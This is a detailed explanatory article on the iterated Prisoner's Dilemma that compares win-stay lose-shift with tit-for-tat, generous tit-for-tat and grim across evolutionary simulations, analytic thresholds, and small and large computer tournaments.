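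Bruce Linster published evolutionary simulations without mistakes in 1992 and 1994. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they used much the same strategies as Nowak and Sigmund's, but only the deterministic versions, 26 in all. No strategy dominated the way win-stay lose-shift had in theirs. Grim usually ended up with more than half the population, and win-stay lose-shift survived as one of several minorities. Grim does badly when there are mistakes, since one wrong move between two grim players sets off a long run of mutual defection. Linster also used different mutation rules, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that win-stay lose-shift needs at least some mistakes in play to take over.

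### Profiting from unconditional cooperators

The last pair in the table shows the other advantage. When win-stay lose-shift defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 5 points and so keeps defecting. The same happens if the cooperator makes the mistake, as in Young's example. The exploitation ends only when either player makes another mistake, and the next mistake after that starts it again. Over a long match, the rule cooperates half the time and defects the other half, so it averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 points per round, while the cooperator averages 1.5.

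This matters more for which strategies can spread than for the points. The next table gives long-run average scores at the conventional payoffs when mistakes are very rare. All of them except those for generous tit-for-tat follow from Imhof and colleagues' formulas.

| Points per round earned by | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
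| **Always cooperate** against | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** against | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** against | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.25 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** against | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** against | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

Each column shows how newcomers would score in a population made up almost entirely of one strategy. In a tit-for-tat population, the residents get 2.25 points a round and an unconditional cooperator gets 3, so unconditional cooperators spread. Once there are enough of them, an always-defector can exploit them for 5 points a round, and the population collapses. In a win-stay lose-shift population, the residents get 3 points and an unconditional cooperator gets 1.5, so unconditional cooperators soon disappear and defectors are left without them to exploit.

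Generous tit-for-tat also recovers from mistakes, so it is a good test of which advantage explains win-stay lose-shift's success. Two players who forgive one defection in three need three rounds on average to return to cooperation, counting the round of the mistake, whereas two win-stay lose-shift players need two. Imhof and colleagues therefore call generous tit-for-tat the less efficient of the two at correcting mistakes. At the conventional payoffs, however, a generous pair loses a combined 3 points per mistake on average, while a win-stay lose-shift pair loses 5 because mutual defection scores so low.

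Generous tit-for-tat cannot keep out unconditional cooperators. If each player makes mistakes with a small probability *e*, a generous player among its own kind averages 3 − 3*e* points, and so does an unconditional cooperator who joins them. Because their scores are equal, the population can drift toward unconditional cooperation. This happened in the run above, where forgiving strategies accumulated and let the defectors back in. Win-stay lose-shift beat tit-for-tat because it recovers from mistakes, but to outlast generous tit-for-tat it also had to exploit unconditional cooperators.

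*The Social Life of Automata* (Sigmund 1998) compares win-stay lose-shift with contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts one round of punishment without hitting back. Both strategies recover quickly from a mistaken move, but contrite tit-for-tat does better against an always-defector, losing only the opening round. However, it does not exploit unconditional cooperators, so they can spread among its players and make it easier for defectors to invade. It also fails when a player wrongly believes that the other has defected, because both then think they are in the right and keep punishing each other. Win-stay lose-shift recovers from such misperceptions.

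### Defectors have to go first

The table also shows that win-stay lose-shift does poorly among defectors, getting 0.5 points against them while they get 1 from each other. Sigmund calls it a seemingly hopeless strategy for invading a population of defectors, and says a retaliating strategy such as tit-for-tat or grim has to take over first.

Pure win-stay lose-shift cannot spread among defectors on its own at the conventional payoffs, because defectors do at least as well as its players in any mixture of the two. The stricter version that won the run above outscores defectors only when it already makes up about 91% of the population. A few tit-for-tat players who sometimes meet each other are enough for that strategy to start growing, because defectors get about 1 point a round whether they meet tit-for-tat or each other, while tit-for-tat gets about 1 from defectors and 2.25 from its own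 kind.

After tit-for-tat has removed the defectors, win-stay lose-shift can also grow from a small share. It gets 2.25 points against the residents, the same as they get against each other, and 3 against its own kind. Generous tit-for-tat can invade at this stage too, and more directly, because it gets 3 against tit-for-tat. Neither successor can easily displace the other once it is established, because the newcomer loses slightly more to mistakes than the residents do. Which one takes over from tit-for-tat therefore depends partly on which mutant appears first. But generous tit-for-tat is liable to collapse later through drift, which gives win-stay lose-shift another chance. Over ten million generations this would favor win-stay lose-shift, the more durable of the two, as the 33 runs to 3 suggest.

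### Thresholds in finite populations

The 1993 result came from simulations at one set of payoffs. Imhof and colleagues calculated the outcome for a finite population in which each strategy's numbers also fluctuate by chance. At each step one player reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, which is a constant plus its average payoff. Its offspring replaces a randomly chosen player and very occasionally switches to another strategy. They used the benefit-and-cost game with endless matches and rare mistakes, and called a strategy "selected" if it fills a very large population almost all the time.

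The answer depends on which strategies are available:

| Strategies in the population | Strategy selected |
|---|---|
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| Always defect, tit-for-tat, always cooperate | Always defect |
| Always defect, win-stay lose-shift, with or without always cooperate | Win-stay lose-shift if *b* > 3*c* and selection is weak, otherwise always defect |
| All four | Win-stay lose-shift if *b* > 2*c*, always defect if *b* < 2*c* |

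Weak selection means that the constant part of fitness is large compared with the payoffs. When payoffs count for more, the threshold for win-stay lose-shift with always defect as its only opponent rises from 3 to about 3.6.

The threshold of 3 follows from comparing payoffs in a population where a share *x* plays win-stay lose-shift and the rest always defect. Win-stay lose-shift averages *b* − *c* against itself and −*c*/2 against defectors, who average *b*/2 against it and 0 against each other. It therefore does better than always defect when *x* is above *c*/(*b* − *c*). At *b* = 3*c* this is one half, so each strategy needs more than half the population to do better than the other. When *b* is above 3*c*, win-stay lose-shift needs less than half.

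If tit-for-tat is present, win-stay lose-shift does not have to invade a population of defectors by itself. It only has to resist defectors once it is established, which it does when *b* > 2*c*, the same condition as R > (T + P)/2. Tit-for-tat is never selected in the four-strategy system, but it lowers the *b*/*c* threshold for win-stay lose-shift from 3 to 2. The paper describes tit-for-tat as the catalyst of cooperation and win-stay lose-shift as the target. These results assume that both players move at the same time, because win-stay lose-shift does not correct mistakes when players take turns.

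The general version of this result requires R > (T + P)/2. With the conventional payoffs the two sides are equal, and mistakes then favor always defecting. If these four pure strategies had been the only ones available, win-stay lose-shift would not have succeeded with those payoffs as it did in 1993. It succeeded because the simulations allowed strategies slightly different from it.

The authors could not prove anything about a system that also includes generous tit-for-tat, so they computed it numerically for 10,000 players with a cost of 1. The table shows the long-run shares with and without a version that forgives one defection in ten:

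| Benefit | Without generous tit-for-tat: win-stay lose-shift | Always defect | With it: win-stay lose-shift | Always defect | Generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 97.4% | 0.4% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 92.0% | 2.0% | 30.3% | 67.4% |
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 3.4% | 94.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Generous tit-for-tat hardly affects win-stay lose-shift when the benefit is 2.5 or more. At lower benefits it replaces always defect as the most common strategy, but only if it doesn't forgive too often. At a benefit of 2, a version that forgives a third of defections has a share of 49%, while one that forgives half has 6%.

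### All memory-one strategies

The outcome might be different if more than four or five strategies could compete. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, used a similar process with 100 players and a 1% chance of a mistake. They first included all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, those whose four numbers are all 0 or 1. They set the benefit to 1 and varied the cost.

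At a cost of 0.2 and moderate selection, win-stay lose-shift was the most common strategy, with a share of 26.0% against 10.9% for always defect. At a cost of 0.6, always defect had 26.6%, grim 21.6% and win-stay lose-shift 7.8%, little more than the 6.25% that each of sixteen equally successful strategies would have. Under much stronger selection, the share of win-stay lose-shift approached 100% at low costs.

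Baek and colleagues call a strategy robust if no single newcomer has a better chance of taking over the population than a newcomer whose strategy makes no difference to its score. In a population of 100, that chance is 1 in 100. Win-stay lose-shift was robust against all fifteen other strategies when the cost of cooperating was low, but not once it reached one half, which matches Imhof and colleagues' threshold of *b* = 2*c*. In the limit of very weak selection, it was the most common strategy up to a cost of about 0.46. When the only strategies available were deterministic ones that ignore the player's own last move, always defect was the most common at every cost, because tit-for-tat replaced always defect, unconditional cooperators replaced tit-for-tat, and always defect replaced them.

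The authors then allowed all probabilities between 0 and 1, as in the 1993 simulations. The most favored strategies at costs up to about 0.45 were again relatives of win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, *x*). But when the cost was low, populations cooperated less than with deterministic strategies, partly because players with *x* below 1 take longer to restore cooperation after a mistake. Another reason is that these strategies aren't stable. In a population that uses a given *x*, a mutant with a slightly higher one recovers faster and spreads, and each such step makes the population easier for defectors to exploit.

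The 1993 winner, with its *x* of 0.946, is therefore less secure than its long dominance suggests. That value protects it from defectors, but selection among its own players pushes *x* up toward a value that no longer does. The run that Brembs describes ended before this happened, if it ever would have. How long such a population lasts depends on how often suitable mutants appear. When newcomers are drawn at random from all possible strategies, few are close enough to the resident strategy to start the rise in *x*.

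### Generous strategies that do better

Win-stay lose-shift is robust against fifteen deterministic rivals, but not against every strategy. Also using the benefit-and-cost game, Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that selection favors to replace win-stay lose-shift in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The robust strategies they found are all generous, meaning that a player using one gets *b* − *c*, the payoff for mutual cooperation, from anyone who always cooperates. If the opponent deviates, both players fall short of *b* − *c*, and the generous player falls shorter. For the simplest kind, the opponent's shortfall is a fixed fraction of the generous player's. In a large population, the strategy is robust only if this fraction is at least about one half, so a successful generous player punishes defection, but mildly. The fraction is 0 for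 generous tit-for-tat with the maximum forgiveness, so opponents get the full *b* − *c* whatever they do and lose nothing by defecting. The fraction is 1 for tit-for-tat, which always shares the loss equally.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated a population of 100 players with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, introducing random memory-one strategies until ten million of them had taken over in turn. The population spent more than 100 times as long near the simplest kind of robust generous strategies as it would have by chance. Nearly all the strategies that selection favored most were generous, and the main exceptions were close to win-stay lose-shift, which selection also strongly favored.

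In separate tests with small sets of well-known strategies and between 2 and 1,000 players, the ranking depended on population size, the mutation rate and the set of strategies. Defectors did best in very small populations, and both win-stay lose-shift and the generous strategies did well in larger ones. The generous strategies sometimes overtook win-stay lose-shift, particularly when mutations were frequent. Win-stay lose-shift remains among the most successful strategies at payoffs that suit it, so these results don't refute the 1993 finding, but they show that its dominance depends on the other strategies present and the mutation rate.

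### More mutation, larger populations

Most of the follow-up studies assumed that mutations are so rare that a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, point out that people in experiments try new strategies far more often. When they raised the mutation rate, populations cooperated even where the benefit *b* was only slightly greater than the cost *c*. With 100 players and memory-one strategies, a rate of 3 to 5% produced the most cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift can't explain cooperation at such low benefits, because it resists defectors only when *b* > 2*c*.

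The explanation uses a population that contains only always defect, generous tit-for-tat and always cooperate. When mutations are rare, unconditional cooperators drift into the generous population and defectors then take it over, much as in the 1993 run. When mutations are frequent, a few defectors are always present. They exploit unconditional cooperators more than generous players, so the unconditional cooperators score lower and cannot spread. Frequent mutation also keeps introducing generous players into populations of defectors, which makes it easier for cooperation to start. With a cost of 0.7, a benefit of 1 and mutation rates of roughly 2.5 to 6%, most players were generous and the cooperation rate was about 0.9.

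When mutation is frequent, a few permanent defectors penalize unconditional cooperators in a generous tit-for-tat population, much as win-stay lose-shift does by exploiting them. This shrinks one of win-stay lose-shift's two advantages over its rivals. The rule came out ahead in the 1993 simulations partly because a new strategy entered only about once every 100 generations, which gave a generous population plenty of time to drift toward unconditional cooperation.

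In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) extended this to populations of up to 100,000 players. The probabilities of cooperating in his new strategies were more often close to 0 or 1, and players chose whether to imitate each other based on only a couple of matches. With 1,000 players or more and enough mutation, populations cooperated almost fully at costs of up to 0.997 for a benefit of 1. At a cost of about 0.95, the median score rose from 54% of the maximum with 100 players to 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. In larger populations, a varied community of cooperative strategies slows the drift toward unconditional cooperation, so periods of cooperation last longer.

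Nowak does not single out win-stay lose-shift as the strategy behind these results, and one of his comparisons is evidence against that explanation. None of the Prisoner's Dilemmas he simulated reached the maximum payoff when he allowed only the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, each with a tiny chance of mistakes, but all of them did when he allowed all memory-one probabilities. The deterministic set includes win-stay lose-shift, tit-for-tat and grim, but no strategy that forgives with a probability between 0 and 1, as generous tit-for-tat does.

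Longer memories may further weaken the case for win-stay lose-shift. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that in noisy evolving populations, strategies that react to several of the opponent's past moves can be more robust than those that also consider the player's own moves. Win-stay lose-shift uses both players' moves from the previous round, and researchers have often cited it as evidence that this is the best way to cope with mistakes.

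## Two small round robins, 2011 and 2012

In an evolutionary simulation, weak strategies die out and the survivors mostly meet one another. In a round robin, every entrant also plays the weak strategies, and those matches count as much as the rest. Win-stay lose-shift took part in two round robins without noise, each with about twenty programs. Both are small enough to go through the opponents and see where the rule earned more or less than tit-for-tat.

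### Nineteen programs in 2012

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran the 2012 tournament for a commentary on Press and Dyson's discovery, to see how the new strategies would do in a field like Axelrod's. Axelrod-Python's overview gives most of the results. ZDGTFT-2, a generous strategy related to the extortionate ones, had the highest average score. Generous tit-for-tat came second, and tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, came third. Win-stay lose-shift finished seventh by average score, one place ahead of the random player, and thirteenth by number of matches won.

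The rankings by score and by wins nearly reverse each other. ZDGTFT-2 came first by score and sixteenth by wins, while the extortioner did nearly the opposite. In the online exchange *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Dyson singled out this reversal as the tournament's main result. The rank correlation is −0.78 over the fifteen entrants for which the overview gives both ranks, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Rapoport and colleagues found −0.10 in Axelrod's first tournament and −0.45 in a noisy 2004 tournament with 223 programs. Thirteenth place in wins is therefore only weak evidence against win-stay lose-shift.

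Ten of the nineteen entrants were memory-one strategies. The table sorts them by whether they are nice and then by q2 + q3, the sum that determines which player comes out ahead in a long match with win-stay lose-shift. The last two columns give long-run points per round.

| Entrant | Four numbers | Nice? | q2 + q3 | Win-stay lose-shift earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | yes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
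| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | yes | 1.33 | 3 | 3 |
| ZDGTFT-2 | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | yes | 1.13 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | yes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Random | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | no | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Joss | (0.9, 0, 0.9, 0) | no | 0.9 | 1.90 | 1 |
| Extortioner | (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) | no | 0.83 | 1.625 | 1 |
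| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | no | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

(The overview prints 1 as Joss's third number, but it describes a tit-for-tat player that cooperates only nine times in ten, which makes it 0.9.)

Robert Young suggested that people who enter tournaments may tend to choose strategies with a sum above 1, which win-stay lose-shift outscores. Three of these ten strategies have such a sum, but all three are nice, so without noise their q2 and q3 never matter. None of the four entrants that defect first has a sum above 1. Win-stay lose-shift could beat one of them, the random player, by luck, and it loses long matches to the other three. So it finished seventh in this field without the help of the opponents Young had in mind.

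Win-stay lose-shift nevertheless earned more than tit-for-tat from those four. Its average scores against them add up to 6.27 points, compared with 5.25 for tit-for-tat. It gets half a point a round less than tit-for-tat against the always-defector but gains more than that against Joss and the extortioner. Joss copies the opponent's last move, except that it defects one time in ten when it should cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, the first such defection starts a series of alternating retaliations, and another one turns the series into permanent mutual defection. Win-stay lose-shift always tries cooperation again after mutual defection, and Joss usually cooperates in the next round, while win-stay lose-shift is defecting. In Axelrod's first tournament, tit-for-tat got only 225 points from Joss in 200 rounds, according to the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, whereas win-stay lose-shift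 would have got about 390.

### Opponents that test the other player

If the field had contained only memory-one strategies, win-stay lose-shift would have outscored tit-for-tat. The other nine entrants based their moves on more than the previous round. Three of them are nice (tit-for-two-tats and two stricter programs, Hard TFT and Hard TF2T), and win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat both earn 3 points a round against these. Five others open with a defection. The scores in the next table are based on Axelrod-Python's definitions, some of which are guesses because Stewart and Plotkin did not specify all their programs.

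| Program | How it plays | Win-stay lose-shift earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard majority | Defects first, and again whenever the opponent has defected at least as often as it has cooperated | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Prober | D, C, C; then always defects if the opponent cooperated in rounds 2 and 3, otherwise tit-for-tat | 2 | 3 |
| Prober 2 | D, C, C; then always cooperates if the opponent played D and C in rounds 2 and 3, otherwise tit-for-tat | 2 | 3 |
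| Prober 3 | D, C; then always defects if the opponent cooperated in round 2, otherwise tit-for-tat | 2 | 2.5 |
| Hard prober | D, D, C, C; then always defects if the opponent cooperated in rounds 2 and 3, otherwise tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 |

The first eight rounds against Prober show what goes wrong:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prober | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
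| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| | | | | | | | | |
| Prober | D | C | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | D | C | D | D | C |

Both rules answer Prober's opening defection by defecting in round 2. Prober cooperates in that round, so tit-for-tat returns to cooperating in round 3. Win-stay lose-shift earns 5 points in round 2 and again in round 3, so it keeps defecting through round 4. By then Prober has started to play tit-for-tat, and the two are in the same three-round cycle that follows a mistake between win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat. Each averages 2 points a round. The match is drawn, as expected against a player whose q2 and q3 add up to 1, but tit-for-tat gets 3 points a round from the same opponent.

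Hard majority does more damage to win-stay lose-shift. After three rounds, win-stay lose-shift has cooperated once and defected twice. From then on it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so its cooperations never again outnumber its defections, and hard majority defects in every remaining round. Against tit-for-tat, hard majority alternates between cooperating and defecting, and each side averages 2.5 points per round.

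In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) suggest a general way to treat such programs, which is to estimate a program's four numbers from the moves it makes against each opponent. They reran Stewart and Plotkin's tournament with matches of 2,000 rounds and repeated each match 60 times. By this method, hard majority's numbers against win-stay lose-shift are close to (0, 0, 0, 0), and its sum q2 + q3 is 0. They also derive that every extortionate strategy must have a sum below 1. Because the estimates depend on the opponent, a long-memory program can have a sum above 1 against one opponent and below 1 against another, so nobody can sort a whole field by this sum without first playing the matches.

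The last entrant, Calculator, plays like Joss for twenty rounds and then either defects for good or plays tit-for-tat, depending on whether it finds a repeating pattern in the opponent's moves. Against the other eighteen programs, tit-for-tat averages 2.57 points a round and win-stay lose-shift 2.38, a total difference of 3.5 points a round over the eighteen matches. Win-stay lose-shift can gain at most 1 point a round on tit-for-tat in the matches against Calculator. This happens if Calculator ends up playing tit-for-tat in both matches after tit-for-tat has already fallen into mutual defection with it.

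Tit-for-tat should therefore have finished above win-stay lose-shift. The overview does not list its rank, but it names a strategy for every place above seventh except fourth, so tit-for-tat was almost certainly fourth. Knight and colleagues give tit-for-tat's cooperation rate in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament as 73.1%. This supports the calculation, since tit-for-tat cooperates as often as its opponents do and the matches worked out here imply a rate between 71% and 74%.

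### Twenty-one programs from LessWrong readers

In 2011 a member of the forum LessWrong invited its readers to a similar contest. He received 25 entries, 21 of them different, and added a random player. Each program played one match of 100 rounds against every other. The payoffs were 7, 4, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and everybody knew the length of the match. These payoffs again put win-stay lose-shift on the borderline, since an always-defector averages (7 + 1)/2 = 4 points a round against it, the same as each player gets when both cooperate.

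Fifteen of the 22 programs cooperated for at least the first 90 rounds with any opponent that did the same. Nine of these fifteen defected at the end, most of them in the last round only. The winner was a version of tit-for-tat that gave up on persistent defectors and always defected in the last two rounds. Only six programs never defected first, and none of them reached the top five. They were win-stay lose-shift, grim, tit-for-two-tats, a program that punished each defection for twelve rounds, and two versions of tit-for-tat.

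One of those versions was tit-for-tat in all but name. Its author had added a chance of about one in two million of cooperating regardless, to make the entry unique. Because the entrants published their rules, one can compare its score with that of win-stay lose-shift match by match:

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| The fourteen others that cooperate until near the end, together | 5,555 | 5,554 |
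| Random player (expected score) | 299 | 299 |
| Always defect | 99 | 50 |
| Defects five times, then always defects if the opponent has cooperated by then | 99 | 50 |
| Defects in round 58 to find out whether it is playing its own copy, and for good if not | 270 | 249 |
| Makes four planned test defections, otherwise mostly tit-for-tat | 389 | 312 |
| Makes one test defection, and defects for good once the opponent has defected three times | 392 | about 149 |
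| **Total** | **7,103** | **about 6,663** |

The table leaves out one opponent, a program that built a statistical model of the other player and is too complicated to follow by hand. It finished below the random player.

Against the fourteen cooperative programs, the two rules differ by a single point, which comes from a program that defects in the last three rounds. Win-stay lose-shift loses 0 to 7 in round 98, defects in round 99, and cooperates in round 100 because mutual defection makes it switch.

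The largest difference comes from the program in the last row. Somewhere between rounds 21 and 30 it defects once and then cooperates twice, so that an opponent that retaliates can return to cooperation. Tit-for-tat retaliates once, and both programs then cooperate until the last two rounds. Win-stay lose-shift defects three times in a row, because it earns 7 points in two of those rounds. After the third defection the other program always defects, so win-stay lose-shift alternates between 0 points and 1 for the remaining seventy or so rounds.

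Win-stay lose-shift lost points against Prober in the 2012 tournament because it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates. This habit helps against an unconditional cooperator but hurts against an opponent that keeps track of defections.

Defecting at the end mattered less. Against a program that cooperates until the last round or the one before, the winner typically got 98 × 4 + 7 + 1 = 400 points and its opponent got 393. Over its fourteen matches with cooperative programs, the winner scored about 40 points more than tit-for-tat. That was enough to separate programs near the top, whose totals were close together, but the gap between tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift was ten times as large.

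The organizer also ran an evolutionary version in which every program started with 90 copies and reproduced according to its points. The always-defector, the random player and two others were gone by the sixth generation, and the remaining uncooperative programs by the fortieth. All fifteen cooperative programs, including win-stay lose-shift, were still there after a hundred generations. By then win-stay lose-shift's weaknesses no longer hurt it, but without mistakes it had no advantage over tit-for-tat either. Only the end of the match still made a difference. In a longer run with some added programs, the one that defected in the last three rounds held more than two thirds of the population after a thousand generations.

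Those added programs came from readers of the organizer's blog, who had sent in eleven entries. He put all 33 programs into one round robin and ran it twice to show the role of chance, since several programs moved partly at random. The standings differed between the two runs. In a 100-round match against the random player alone, the standard deviation of the score is about 16 points for tit-for-tat and about 29 for win-stay lose-shift. The 40-point advantage from defecting at the end is not much larger than that. Chance in a few matches would hardly close a gap of 440 points.

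The new opponents changed the order more than luck did. The program that had won the original tournament now finished around fifteenth.

### A cooperative field helps tit-for-tat too

Both fields were cooperative, which explains why win-stay lose-shift placed respectably. In 2012 it cooperated throughout with nine of the nineteen entrants, counting itself, and in 2011 it cooperated until near the end with fourteen of its twenty-one opponents. Programs like the always-defector and the extortioner could not equal the points it earned in those matches.

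But tit-for-tat, grim and every other nice program collected the same points. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, class tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and grim as partners, which share the payoff for mutual cooperation with anyone willing to do likewise and punish those who are not. A field full of partners raises all their scores equally, so it cannot by itself put one ahead of another. It only narrows the differences between them, because the matches in which they score differently make up a smaller part of the total.

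Knight and colleagues conclude that cooperative fields like Axelrod's and Stewart and Plotkin's are especially favorable to tit-for-tat. They added Stewart and Plotkin's entrants to the field of Axelrod's second tournament and found that the average cooperation rate stayed high, at about 73%. ZDGTFT-2 came first with 2.834 points a round, Borufsen's program second with 2.825, generous tit-for-tat third with 2.819 and tit-for-tat fourth with 2.812. The three programs that beat tit-for-tat did so by less than 1%, and all of them have some way of ending a series of retaliations.

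Which of the two rules does better depends on the uncooperative minority of opponents. Win-stay lose-shift gains on tit-for-tat against opponents that, like Joss and the extortioner, keep slipping in defections and never take the first step out of mutual defection. Tit-for-tat gains against opponents that defect once as a test and then reciprocate, or that always defect. Stewart and Plotkin's field had more opponents of the second kind. Four more entries like Joss would have brought the two rules about level and made the field less cooperative.

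### How much depends on the format

Tit-for-tat's own record also depended on which other programs happened to be entered. In Axelrod's first tournament it scored 597 points against Downing's program, while six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against Downing's. If Downing's program is removed from the table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint and the scores are recalculated, Rudy Nydegger's program wins with an average of 509 points a match, and tit-for-tat comes second with 498. Hilbe and colleagues recall that tit-for-two-tats would have won that tournament if anybody had submitted it.

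The two-stage contests that Rapoport and colleagues constructed from the same scores also suggest that the format affects which program wins. Tit-for-tat reached the three-program final in 42.1% of them, more often than any other entrant, but won only about a quarter of those finals. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won nearly three quarters of its finals. Nice programs took 99.7% of the titles, so a finalist mostly met other nice programs and had no weak opponents left to gain points from.

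Judging by the scores, defection in the last two rounds decided these finals. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 600 against tit-for-tat's 595, which is the result if both cooperate for 198 rounds and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program then defects twice (198 × 3 + 5 + 1 against 198 × 3 + 0 + 1). The program by Stein and Amnon Rapoport had the same scores against tit-for-tat, and it won 24.8% of the two-stage contests, second only to Tideman and Chieruzzi's. Axelrod still counted both programs as nice. Win-stay lose-shift would also have scored 595 in these matches, so a final among cooperative programs would not have separated it from tit-for-tat either.

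Larger fields are less sensitive to single entrants. Knight and colleagues took the 63 programs of Axelrod's second tournament and added one, two, three or four newcomers from a library of 209, in every possible combination. Tit-for-tat still won 85%, 72%, 61% and 75% of these tournaments respectively. In each of the two small round robins, one opponent accounts for more than half of tit-for-tat's lead over win-stay lose-shift. That opponent is the program with the single test defection in 2011 and hard majority in 2012. Tit-for-tat stays ahead in both tournaments even without that opponent.

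## Large computer tournaments, with and without noise

In a field of twenty programs, one unusual opponent can determine how far apart tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift finish. Volunteers have since programmed about 200 strategies in an open-source library, so researchers can run tournaments ten times as large and repeat them enough times to average out luck.

### 176 programs

*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports the most thorough single tournament, a round robin of 176 programs with the conventional payoffs and matches of 200 rounds. The programs did not know how long a match would last and could not recognize their opponents, and the team left out programs that defect in the last round. Because 53 of the programs move partly at random, the team played the whole tournament 50,000 times and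 ranked the programs by median score.

Programs that the team had trained by computer took the first eleven places. For most of these programs, an algorithm made small changes to 40 candidates, scored them against the other programs in the library, kept the ten best and repeated this for 500 generations. The best trained program averaged 2.955 points a round. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments, and neither it nor win-stay lose-shift made the top fifteen.

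Knight's slides *Reproducing Research on Cooperation* (2021) show where the others finished. One slide lists the programs of the 2017 tournament in order of median score. Another lists 260 programs, including the surviving entries from Axelrod's second tournament, apparently also in order of score.

| Strategy | Four numbers | Place among 176 | Place among 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained memory-one strategy | (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12) | 10 | 9 |
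| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 24 | not listed |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | 40 | 54 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 58 | 67 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 62 | 135 |
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 104 | 158 |
| Win-stay lose-shift with 5% mistakes of its own | (0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | 124 | 206 |

In the first list, win-stay lose-shift finishes about a third of the way down, just behind tit-for-tat. In the second, tit-for-tat finishes about a quarter of the way down and win-stay lose-shift finishes below the middle. The added programs from Axelrod's second tournament probably explain much of the difference, since Knight and colleagues found that the field in that tournament suits tit-for-tat particularly well.

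The last row of the table shows a version of win-stay lose-shift that makes the wrong move one time in twenty, while most of its opponents make no mistakes. It finishes 62 places lower than the pure rule. Two copies of the rule recover from a mistake within two rounds, but nearly every opponent in this varied field uses a different strategy, and many do not return to cooperation so easily.

### What training kept and what it dropped

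The trained memory-one strategy is a useful comparison for win-stay lose-shift because the two differ in only two probabilities of cooperating. Both cooperate after mutual cooperation, and both defect again after defecting against a cooperator. After cooperating against a defector, the trained strategy cooperates again about half the time, whereas win-stay lose-shift always defects. After mutual defection, the trained strategy cooperates only 12% of the time, whereas win-stay lose-shift always cooperates.

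When Harper and colleagues limited the training to memory-one strategies without randomness, the algorithm settled on grim. Grim differs from win-stay lose-shift only in what it does after mutual defection, yet it finished 38 places higher. The next table shows why, with long-run points per round against three opponents that ignore what has happened:

| | Always defect | Cooperates 50% of the time | Cooperates 95% of the time |
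|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 1 | 2.25 | 2.95 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift earns** | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.83 |
| **Trained strategy earns** | 0.80 | 2.70 | 4.41 |
| **Grim earns** | 1 | 3 | 4.80 |

Against an opponent that never reacts, cooperating only loses points, so grim does best. Win-stay lose-shift scores well against the nearly unconditional cooperator, but it would score higher if it didn't return to cooperation after every mutual defection. Grim does worse against opponents that defect once as a test and would then have cooperated. The trained strategy ignores about half of these tests, which probably explains why it finished above grim.

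Nowak and Sigmund claimed two advantages for win-stay lose-shift: it exploits generous opponents and it recovers from mistakes. The first advantage therefore holds up well in a large field of strategies. Training that rewarded total points fully kept the habit of exploiting generous opponents but dropped the automatic return to cooperation, which recovery from mistakes depends on.

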